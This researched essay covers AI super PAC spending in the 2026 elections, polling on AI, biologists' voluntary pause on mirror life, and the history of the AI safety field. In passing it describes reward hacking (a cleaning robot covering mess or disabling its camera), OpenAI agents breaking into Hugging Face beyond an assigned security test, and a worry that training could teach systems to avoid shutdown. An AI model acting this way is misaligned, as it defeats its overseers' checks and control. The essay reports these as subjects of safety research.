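Andreessen's side prepared for the next political fight by backing Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The group wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws.

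A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its best-known backer, Anthropic, gave $20 million to a related non-profit that opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws (WYSU, 2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections, though such a gift can free other money for campaigns. By June the safety side had spent nearly $28 million and its opponents $22 million (Fortune, 2026).

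Both networks spent heavily on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Sledge puts the combined figure lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation.

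The networks were much quieter in the general election. Just before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sataua gives these results for some of the most competitive:

| Race | Network and candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
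| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

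AI groups spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That goes too far, because most Republicans backed by either network lost on a night when Democrats won control of Congress. Overall win rates are also a poor guide, because they include safe seats. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group whose methods the AI networks copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

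Voters' anger about AI was easier to see in votes on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping several Democrats win. Data centres use a lot of land and electricity, though, so a local vote on one is weak evidence of how people rate the risk of extinction.

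### What the public thinks

Most Americans want more control over AI than accelerationists do. The table shows poll results from the Pew Research Center, Gallup, YouGov, NBC News and the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence when it commissioned its poll.

| Poll | What people were choosing between or rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 (5,410 adults) | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
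| Gallup, spring 2025 (about 3,100 adults) | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% chose rules, 9% speed |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concern about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 (2,000 adults) | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
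| NBC News, March 2026 (1,000 registered voters) | Whether the risks of AI outweigh its benefits | 57% said risks, 34% benefits |

Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. During the fight over SB 1047, opponents published a poll that described the bill in terms supporters called loaded. People from both sides then agreed on a fairer version, and Californians backed the bill by 62 per cent to 25. The bill's sponsors cited a different poll that found 77 per cent support. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still reasonably answer "somewhat concerned" to YouGov's question.

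Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 per cent in August 2023. Between those surveys, two open letters appeared, Hinton resigned, and millions of people began using chatbots. The survey answers don't show how much each contributed to the rise.

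The next two years are more informative because OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, safety researchers resigned and complained in public, and the industry fought over SB 1047. Pew's figure barely moved, at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. That question covers all businesses, so trust in AI developers could have fallen at the same time. Still, if the quarrels had badly damaged public confidence, these surveys would probably show some sign of it.

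None of these pollsters asked whether people had heard of the disputes, so their polls cannot directly measure the disputes' effect. The polls also predate September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation reached a far larger audience than any earlier one. Campaign observers who spoke to Sledge blamed the industry's political trouble mainly on data centres and the threat to jobs. One of them, Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen, added that the public despised systems whose makers say the technology will automate jobs "and maybe kill us all". If he is right, the insiders' warnings have made people who already disliked AI for other reasons trust its makers even less.

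## Biologists who turned against building mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists, several of whom had been trying to build mirror life, asked their colleagues never to build it. Mirror life means organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of those in nature. Nobody has made such an organism. The warning caused much less of a split than the resignations at AI companies did, because leading researchers on mirror cells signed it.

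Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms that, like a left and a right hand, cannot be turned to match each other. Chemists call this property chirality. With few exceptions, living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Someone would have to make one in a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and a cell with only a few reversed parts would sicken or die.

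### Why natural defences might fail

Handedness matters because molecules in living things bind to one another by shape. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna (Kate) Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares them to hands and gloves: "My left glove won't fit my right hand." Immune cells carry receptors that fit molecules on ordinary bacteria. Mirror versions of those molecules would fit badly or not at all, so the body might respond late or weakly. In people and other vertebrates, the first response also helps start antibody production, so an early failure could weaken the later immune response too.

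Outside the body, viruses and microscopic predators kill huge numbers of bacteria. They also depend on molecules of the usual handedness, and might be unable to infect or digest a mirror bacterium. The bacterium could then spread with few natural enemies and infect people, animals and plants.

James Smith directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that promotes discussion of these risks. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with close ties to effective altruism, that his first question had been what mirror bacteria would eat. Some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, as a ball is, and Smith thinks the human body contains enough of them for mirror bacteria to grow. They would still have fewer foods available than ordinary bacteria do, which is one reason to doubt that they would take over.

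Nobody can test the immune argument directly without a mirror cell, so the best evidence comes from mirror proteins, which do not reliably trigger antibodies and resist being cut up for immune cells to inspect. But a growing bacterium would damage tissue, and the immune system reacts to damage as well as to foreign molecules. Smith accepts that some defences might still work, but points out that people can die when only one part of the immune system fails. He cites MyD88 deficiency, a rare disorder in which about 30 per cent of patients die before the age of two. Those patients are fighting ordinary bacteria, some of which are well adapted to living in people, so the comparison is good evidence that a gap in immunity can be deadly but weaker evidence that a mirror bacterium could exploit one.

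In *Don't Make Mirror Life*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, the host asked Adamala whether mirror life would spread as fast as grey goo. She expected an "extremely slow crawling apocalypse". She would bet that ordinary life would eventually evolve a way to eat it, but she did not want anyone to take that risk, because evolution might take too long.

### What the scientists asked for

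*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) set out the warning in *Science*. Its 38 authors came from ten countries and included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists, specialists in biological weapons and accidents, and two Nobel laureates. They released a 299-page technical report with it. Most of them had been sceptical at first, but they concluded that they could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

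They did not say how likely this was. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the article, told reporters that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate" (IFLScience). McCarty and Moorhouse note in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report.

The argument does not depend on disaster being likely, because the possible harm is irreversible and the group expected little benefit. Jonathan Jones, another signatory, said in a statement from his laboratory, TSL, that scientists could refrain from building mirror life "without sacrificing any important scientific research". That is hard to know in advance, and Adamala and Glass acknowledge in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that many breakthroughs in synthetic biology were unforeseen and depended on scientists'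 freedom to follow their curiosity. They argue that mirror life should be an exception, like experiments with live smallpox virus, which governments already restrict.

The group made specific recommendations:

- Nobody should be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders should say publicly that they will not pay for it.
- Governments should also prevent anyone from making certain large components, such as a complete mirror genome, and consider monitoring sales of some starting materials.
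- Scientists should remain free to study mirror molecules that do not lead towards an organism, and most work on synthetic cells of normal handedness should continue.

The biologists called for relinquishment, as Bill Joy had in 2000, but only of mirror life, which is much easier to define than the knowledge he wanted to limit. They would change their minds only if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it, which Max More's proactionary principle was meant to prevent.

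The biologists also rejected the Foresight Institute's safeguard of making replicators depend on an artificial "vitamin". Biologists can design bacteria with a similar dependence, and Adamala accepts that a mirror cell needing dozens of rare ingredients could be very safe against accidents. But she still worries that someone would deliberately remove the safeguards. Once one laboratory showed how to make a mirror bacterium, others could also copy the method and leave the safeguards out.

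Sealed laboratories would not solve the problem either. Suppose twenty laboratories worked with mirror bacteria for twenty-five years, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak per year, a figure invented for illustration. Over 500 laboratory-years, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. People can contain or treat most germs that escape. Adamala and colleagues thought that drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places from mirror bacteria, but that nobody could deploy them across the living world.

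### How the builders changed their minds

Chemists outside the effort had seen the danger decades earlier. In 1992 a team in California made a mirror-image version of an enzyme from HIV. James Brewster and Michael Laskowski of Purdue University responded with a letter warning that escaped mirror life would have "a built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". They advised anyone who wanted to build mirror life to think it through first.

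Interest in building mirror life grew anyway. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a team that planned to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to McCarty and Moorhouse, and some of the recipients later signed the warning. Public funders in China and Germany also paid for mirror biology, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

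Adamala told The Cognitive Revolution that a grant for her mirror-cell project was one of the first she won after starting her own laboratory. Around the same time she began working with biosafety specialists, whose questions gradually changed her mind. She is not an immunologist or an evolutionary biologist, and she had assumed that engineers could build in enough protection. She admits that she was excited about the uses and perhaps "trying not to think too hard about the possible downsides". The biologists trying to build mirror cells needed people from other fields to show them what a working cell might do, whereas Drexler had described the dangers of his own machines himself.

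John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who had helped make the first bacterium with a synthetic genome, had also begun work on a mirror cell in about 2018. He, Smith and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak later coordinated the group that wrote the warning. Smith says he was convinced partly because leading immunologists and ecologists had looked for a flaw in the argument and found none. Their failure to find one is evidence for the argument, but anyone who remained unconvinced would presumably not have signed, so agreement among the signatories is weak evidence of opinion in the wider field.

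Unlike the companies that Foresight had asked to follow its guidelines, Adamala abandoned a funded project. But she was at least a decade from building a mirror cell, and she could continue her work on ordinary synthetic cells.

Going public also carried a risk, because a long report on how dangerous an organism might be could interest people who want to cause harm. Smith now worries about them more than about well-meaning scientists. Adamala responds that if the original researchers had stopped quietly, somebody else might have found the idea appealing and started again. She and Glass also feared that an accident would damage public trust in the rest of synthetic biology.

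### Conferences, funders and a voluntary pause

In 2025 scientists met to discuss the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and then in Manchester, and the organisers planned another meeting in Singapore. At a conference in California marking fifty years since biologists met at Asilomar to discuss gene splicing, participants signed an appeal against mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for research aimed at creating it, or have told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling it. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, went less far and added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

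By March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board had published a brief on mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports its warning that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so increase the number of people who might try. In July 2026 Ireland knew of no group still trying to build a mirror organism.

Much of this attention came from the same small group. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which eleven of the article's authors advise, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop in September 2025. Adamala joined the committee behind the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), which includes a mirror microorganism for capturing carbon among its eight case studies. Matthew Nicotra, another signatory, helped to write *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*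 (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) for the RAND Corporation. Such overlap is natural among experts on a new subject, but it means that discussions of mirror life at many institutions do not amount to independent confirmations.

The pause is still largely voluntary. According to Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), RAND researchers concluded in August 2026 that people recognised mirror biology as a problem for governments but were making no concerted effort to govern it.

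### Medicines and the disputed line

Hardly anyone in the debate argues for building a mirror bacterium soon. The disagreements are about how strong the evidence is and how much other research a ban should cover.

Drug researchers value mirror molecules because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. ASM's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that mirror versions of small proteins could make longer-lasting medicines, and that some drugs made from mirror nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA, are already in clinical trials. It is useful for the immune system to ignore a drug, and safe in this respect because the drug cannot multiply. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that participants at the September workshop saw large benefits and few risks in such molecules, though it summarizes individual views that the Academies did not endorse.

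Several participants were less sure about the organism. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking and that views on it varied. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. Others questioned whether one could compete for food outdoors. These doubts are reasonable. Researchers could settle some of them by testing how immune systems respond to harmless mirror molecules, but testing how mirror bacteria compete in soil would require making the bacteria.

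The hardest question was where to draw the line. Andrew Ellington suggested it might be at a mirror ribosome, a version of the cell structure that makes proteins, which nobody has fully built. Joel Schneider replied in effect that there might still be large technical obstacles between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. Stopping before a mirror ribosome would leave a wide margin of safety, but it could also deprive patients of treatments, since a mirror ribosome might make mirror proteins for medicines much easier to produce. A later line, such as the complete genome named in the *Science* article, would allow more research but leave less time to react if someone crossed it. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to choose measures of this kind. Smith wanted clear stopping points at which scientists would review the evidence before going on.

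GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), a Geneva foundation's account of its session at the World Health Organization, raises a different doubt. Mainstream public agencies paid for the early science, while philanthropies and networks linked to longtermism and existential risk have been associated with the alarm. Donors who already worry about extinction may have given the subject more prominence than biologists would have on their own. But their money doesn't explain why Adamala and Glass argued against their own projects, and it doesn't affect whether an immune receptor can bind to a mirror molecule.

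### The Asilomar precedent

Biologists had paused their own work once before, in the early 1970s, when recombinant DNA was new. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed an experiment with DNA from a monkey virus after colleagues warned that altered gut bacteria might spread the DNA to people. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance. Researchers generally complied.

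About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter rules for experiments they judged more dangerous. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists would continue to defer a few of the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened.

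Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. His complaint was fair because the people judging the danger wanted to resume their research. The organisers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Scientists again led the discussion of mirror life, but this time the leading figures argued against their own interests. They also treated deliberate misuse as a central problem, which is partly why they refused to rely on the containment measures that had allowed the earlier pause to end.

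### Why agreement came more easily

Most specialists thought mirror life was ten to thirty years away, whereas biologists in 1974 were giving up experiments that they could have done that week and wanted a way to resume. No company was selling mirror life or had promised it to investors, and Smith saw no strong commercial reason to make it. Calls to halt superintelligence, by contrast, ask companies to give up the product on which they have staked their future. Chemists could also make mirror medicines without mirror bacteria, so no one could plausibly argue that people would die waiting for the bacteria, as Max More and Marc Andreessen had argued about other delayed technologies.

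Adamala drew a similar contrast with AI, telling The Cognitive Revolution that AI was already "out of the box" and too useful to give up, whereas people could still stop mirror life before it existed. Her host, Nathan Labenz, replied that AI was only partly made, much as scientists have mirror molecules but no mirror organism. His comparison suggests that people could still refuse to build more dangerous kinds of AI, but the financial incentives differ. A drug company can profit from mirror molecules without wanting a mirror bacterium, while AI companies expect each more capable system to earn more than the last.

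Biologists could agree easily because mirror life was still a distant prospect, but that may change. Adamala said the best objection she had heard was that mirror life is too far off to worry about. But the research that scientists want to protect, on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells, also brings a mirror cell closer. Smith thinks AI could make one possible sooner than usually forecast, and says that George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the warning, thinks someone might succeed within a couple of years. As the remaining steps become fewer and cheaper, the pause will depend less on the few laboratories that once wanted to build a mirror cell and more on governments and suppliers, which have not yet agreed on what to forbid.

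## How earlier disputes shaped the meaning of AI safety

Established biologists led the discussion of mirror life, so their colleagues listened from the start. AI safety, like molecular nanotechnology, began among outsiders. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was planning how to build up research on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to learn from other young fields, so Luke Muehlhauser, formerly of MIRI, studied how they had grown.

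### A funder's lessons from nanotechnology

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) covers cases chosen because they resembled AI safety in mid-2016 and had usable histories. Muehlhauser studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and several others, including cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, much more quickly. He read or skimmed published accounts, and he had also talked to early advocates of nanotechnology over the years but had no notes he could publish.

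Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had both grown unusually slowly, and Muehlhauser thought their advocates had made the same mistakes. They wrote for the general public before doing much technical work. This annoyed scientists, who saw unproven ideas getting more attention than their own and wrongly suspected that the publicity was bringing in a lot of money. The advocates also dismissed cryobiology and chemistry, the fields they most needed recruits and grants from. Scientists in those fields then shut them out. According to a history by a cryonicist, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional societies to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels.

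Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" whether any of this had much effect, and he acknowledged that doubts about feasibility might fully explain the slow growth. His caution was justified. He wrote that President Bush created the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003, but it was already several years old by then, and its designers had ignored Drexler from the beginning.

His study of bioethics also weakens the lesson. Bioethicists annoyed doctors too, yet by his estimate they transformed medical ethics with $10 million to $20 million of early philanthropy. They succeeded largely because doctors had neglected the subject. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 about 84 per cent of schools did. A new field can apparently survive annoying the people in an established one if they have left important work undone.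 AI safety had a similar opening in 2015, when few machine-learning researchers were studying how to control very capable AI.

### Problems that machine-learning researchers could work on

AI safety's early advocates had already made the first two mistakes on Muehlhauser's list. MIRI found many of its supporters through blogs and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and Yudkowsky wrote scornfully about people who tried to build general AI without a theory of safety. Some leading researchers were scornful in return, including Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

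The approach to AI safety changed in 2015. That January the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI, then published an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which defined the subject as preventing accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They argued that people could discuss such accidents without bringing in superintelligence, and that bringing it in could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

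They described five problems, using a cleaning robot as their main example:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it covers the mess up or switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not a dropped phone.
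- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect these problems to older fears. For example, they relate side effects to Bostrom's story of a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips. But a researcher could study side effects without believing in such a superintelligence, and could publish the results at an ordinary conference.

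The paper came out a year before Muehlhauser's study, so it cannot have been based on his advice. But the people involved knew one another. Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both co-wrote the paper, were advising Open Philanthropy by March 2017, when it granted OpenAI $30 million. The remark about speculation shows that the change of tone was deliberate, though machine-learning researchers may also have preferred problems they could test.

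The new research soon proved useful to people who weren't concerned about extinction. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. Companies later used the same method to make chatbots follow instructions. Offering a useful technique probably did more for the field's standing than politeness did, and Drexler's supporters had never been able to offer chemists one.

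Conference papers show that AI safety escaped nanotechnology's fate. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent.

### Warning the public again

In 2023 many safety researchers went back to warning the public about extinction, most visibly in that spring's open letters. Safety's share of conference papers still rose, from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 4 per cent in 2024, although other scientists should have pushed these researchers away if Muehlhauser's lesson held everywhere. The success of ChatGPT could account for much of the increase. But this time the technical work had come before the publicity, and the people giving the warnings included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom other scientists couldn't easily exclude because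 they had helped to found the field.

The warnings did less to mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. They find that people are more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before Jacob Coxon's resignation, but voters' anger about data centres in 2026 fits their account reasonably well.

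### Drexler's second redesign

Drexler turned to AI himself, as a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he questioned the usual fear of a single machine that improves itself into a superintelligence. He noted that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as gathering data, designing models and testing them. Companies could automate these tasks one at a time. Progress could then speed up enormously without any single machine improving itself, because the improvement would come from the whole research process.

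Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", each of which would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing an engine, and then stop. One service would develop new services, so together they could do anything a superintelligence could. He had earlier made a very similar change to his nanotechnology proposals, replacing free-roaming replicators with a factory whose parts could do nothing outside it. Both proposals allowed rapid growth without independent machines.

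The main objection is that customers want AI that acts independently. A company that lets its AI act without waiting for approval will often beat one that doesn't, and by 2026 companies were selling agents that worked unsupervised for long periods. Giving agents a limited task also does not guarantee that they will stay within it, since OpenAI's agents had been assigned only a security test when they broke into Hugging Face.

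Drexler still holds the general view. In his 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas developers select AI systems for performing tasks. He proposes treating intelligence as a resource that people can organise in different ways, such as having some systems check others. Yann LeCun makes a similar argument, and both must address the possibility that training a system to finish long tasks will teach it to avoid being switched off.

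### The claim that it is all one ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, see much less difference between the two sides of these disputes. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig at the time, according to the site's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In a 2024 paper, they argued that these overlapping ideologies descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and motivate much of the effort to build general AI. DAIR adds that the movement uses the language of "safety" to avoid accountability for harm.

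Many of the same people moved from space settlement to nanotechnology to the extropians' mailing list. There is also a documented link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But an idea's origins are weak evidence of whether it is true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were also eugenicists, and their methods still work. To show that eugenics still affects AI safety, critics need evidence about what people in the field now believe and do.

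Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that people as opposed as Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share some premises, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours could spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to the agreement a medieval peasant would notice between Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections. But Brennan argues that sharing premises is different from sharing an ideology, and that plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

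Brennan also argues that the dispute is mostly about facts. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they give special weight to future generations. This is a good answer to the claim that concern about AI depends on longtermism. The rest of the article is more uneven. Brennan spends much of it attacking Torres's calls to halt technological innovation, which have no bearing on whether the seven movements belong together, and does not answer the argument about eugenics.

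Gebru and Torres's best argument, which doesn't depend on the acronym, is that nobody can properly test an undefined system like general AI for safety. They make it in the abstract of their paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but they have no such list of conditions for a machine that is supposed to do anything. Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres count as part of the bundle, has also argued for years that developers have no adequate way to establish that such a machine is safe.

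### Whether safety was a disguise

Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that its leaders kept the extropians' goals but presented them as humanitarian work. On her account, transhumanists first promised that their technologies would save lives, then found that warning about the technologies worked better.

Some of Gleiberman's evidence is strong. In 2002, years before effective altruism had a name, the Singularity Institute asked donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" It promised that superintelligence would be a cheaper remedy for cancer, AIDS and hunger than tackling each directly. Gleiberman also points out that the projects the FTX Future Fund, an effective altruist foundation, wanted to support in 2022 closely resembled the extropians' plans of the late 1980s.

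The history of the funding fits less well with the idea that effective altruism was a disguise for transhumanism. Holden Karnofsky, who had publicly criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk and led Open Philanthropy as it became the field's largest funder. If effective altruism had been meant to advance transhumanism from the start, one of its most influential figures is unlikely to have begun by opposing that project. It seems more likely that transhumanists persuaded him and others over several years. Gleiberman could reply that the result was the same, because charitable money still went to causes that transhumanists had chosen.

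Her claim that "AI safety" was a respectable replacement for "Friendly AI" is only partly right. Researchers who trained simulated robots were publishing on safe exploration before 2016. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found in *AI Safety for Everyone* that early work of this kind mainly addressed technical problems in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and that researchers discussed human values explicitly only later. The phrase therefore suited people inside and outside the movement. Some insiders came to dislike it, and by 2023 Yudkowsky and others were using the joke name "AI notkilleveryoneism" because companies also used "safety" for stopping chatbots from saying offensive things.

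### Whether fear of extinction hides present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, agreed that talk of extinction was taking attention away from those harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that this need not happen. One subject can gain only at the other's expense if the total attention to AI's dangers is fixed, but warnings about extinction might also make people take all of those dangers more seriously. He says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, and he treats this as a question for experiments.

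Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned people to read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

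The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual test by luck. They therefore applied a stricter standard, and only the results marked "clear" met it.

| What people rated | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential disaster (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | +0.25, clear |
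| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the idea of distraction, but it narrowly missed the stricter standard and did not recur in a larger sample. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, welcomes the finding but objects that Hoes called the existential risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. Her wording at least suggests she was not trying to help the people who warn about extinction.

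The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening articles don't make readers forget about discrimination or job losses. They are weaker evidence about governments and donors, because a participant can rate two dangers highly, but a minister with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Participants also answered right after reading, so the experiments could not detect the effect of years of coverage.

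By Silva's count, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the total, so safety did not drive ethics out of the conferences. Ethics might have grown faster without the competition, but we can't tell from the totals.

### What the word covers

People who study AI safety still disagree about what it is. In 2016, *Concrete Problems* defined it as accident prevention. Five years later, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) still associated the AI safety community with extinction, and it associated the fairness community with inequality and the robotics community with accidents.

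Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with unreliable or unusual data. Only a few directly discussed existential risk. They concluded that AI safety continues the kind of work engineers have long done on aircraft and medicines, and that defining it by extinction drives away people who could contribute. How they searched partly determined this result, because they looked for words such as "robust", which brings in ordinary engineering, and left out the online forums where people worried about extinction do much of their writing.

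Silva chose a narrower definition, based on the policies of the leading AI companies, and put general work on reliability in a separate category. Even so, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks. Most of the safety papers were about understanding how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Companies often publish research on catastrophic risks outside conferences, so its true share is probably higher.

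Silva is mainly concerned with who gets left out of safety research. Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities, partly because the definition of safety put most research on bias in the ethics category. But several of the ethics papers showed that toxic-language filters harm speakers of African American English. These filters are safety measures, and a narrow definition of safety makes it easy to overlook the harm they do.

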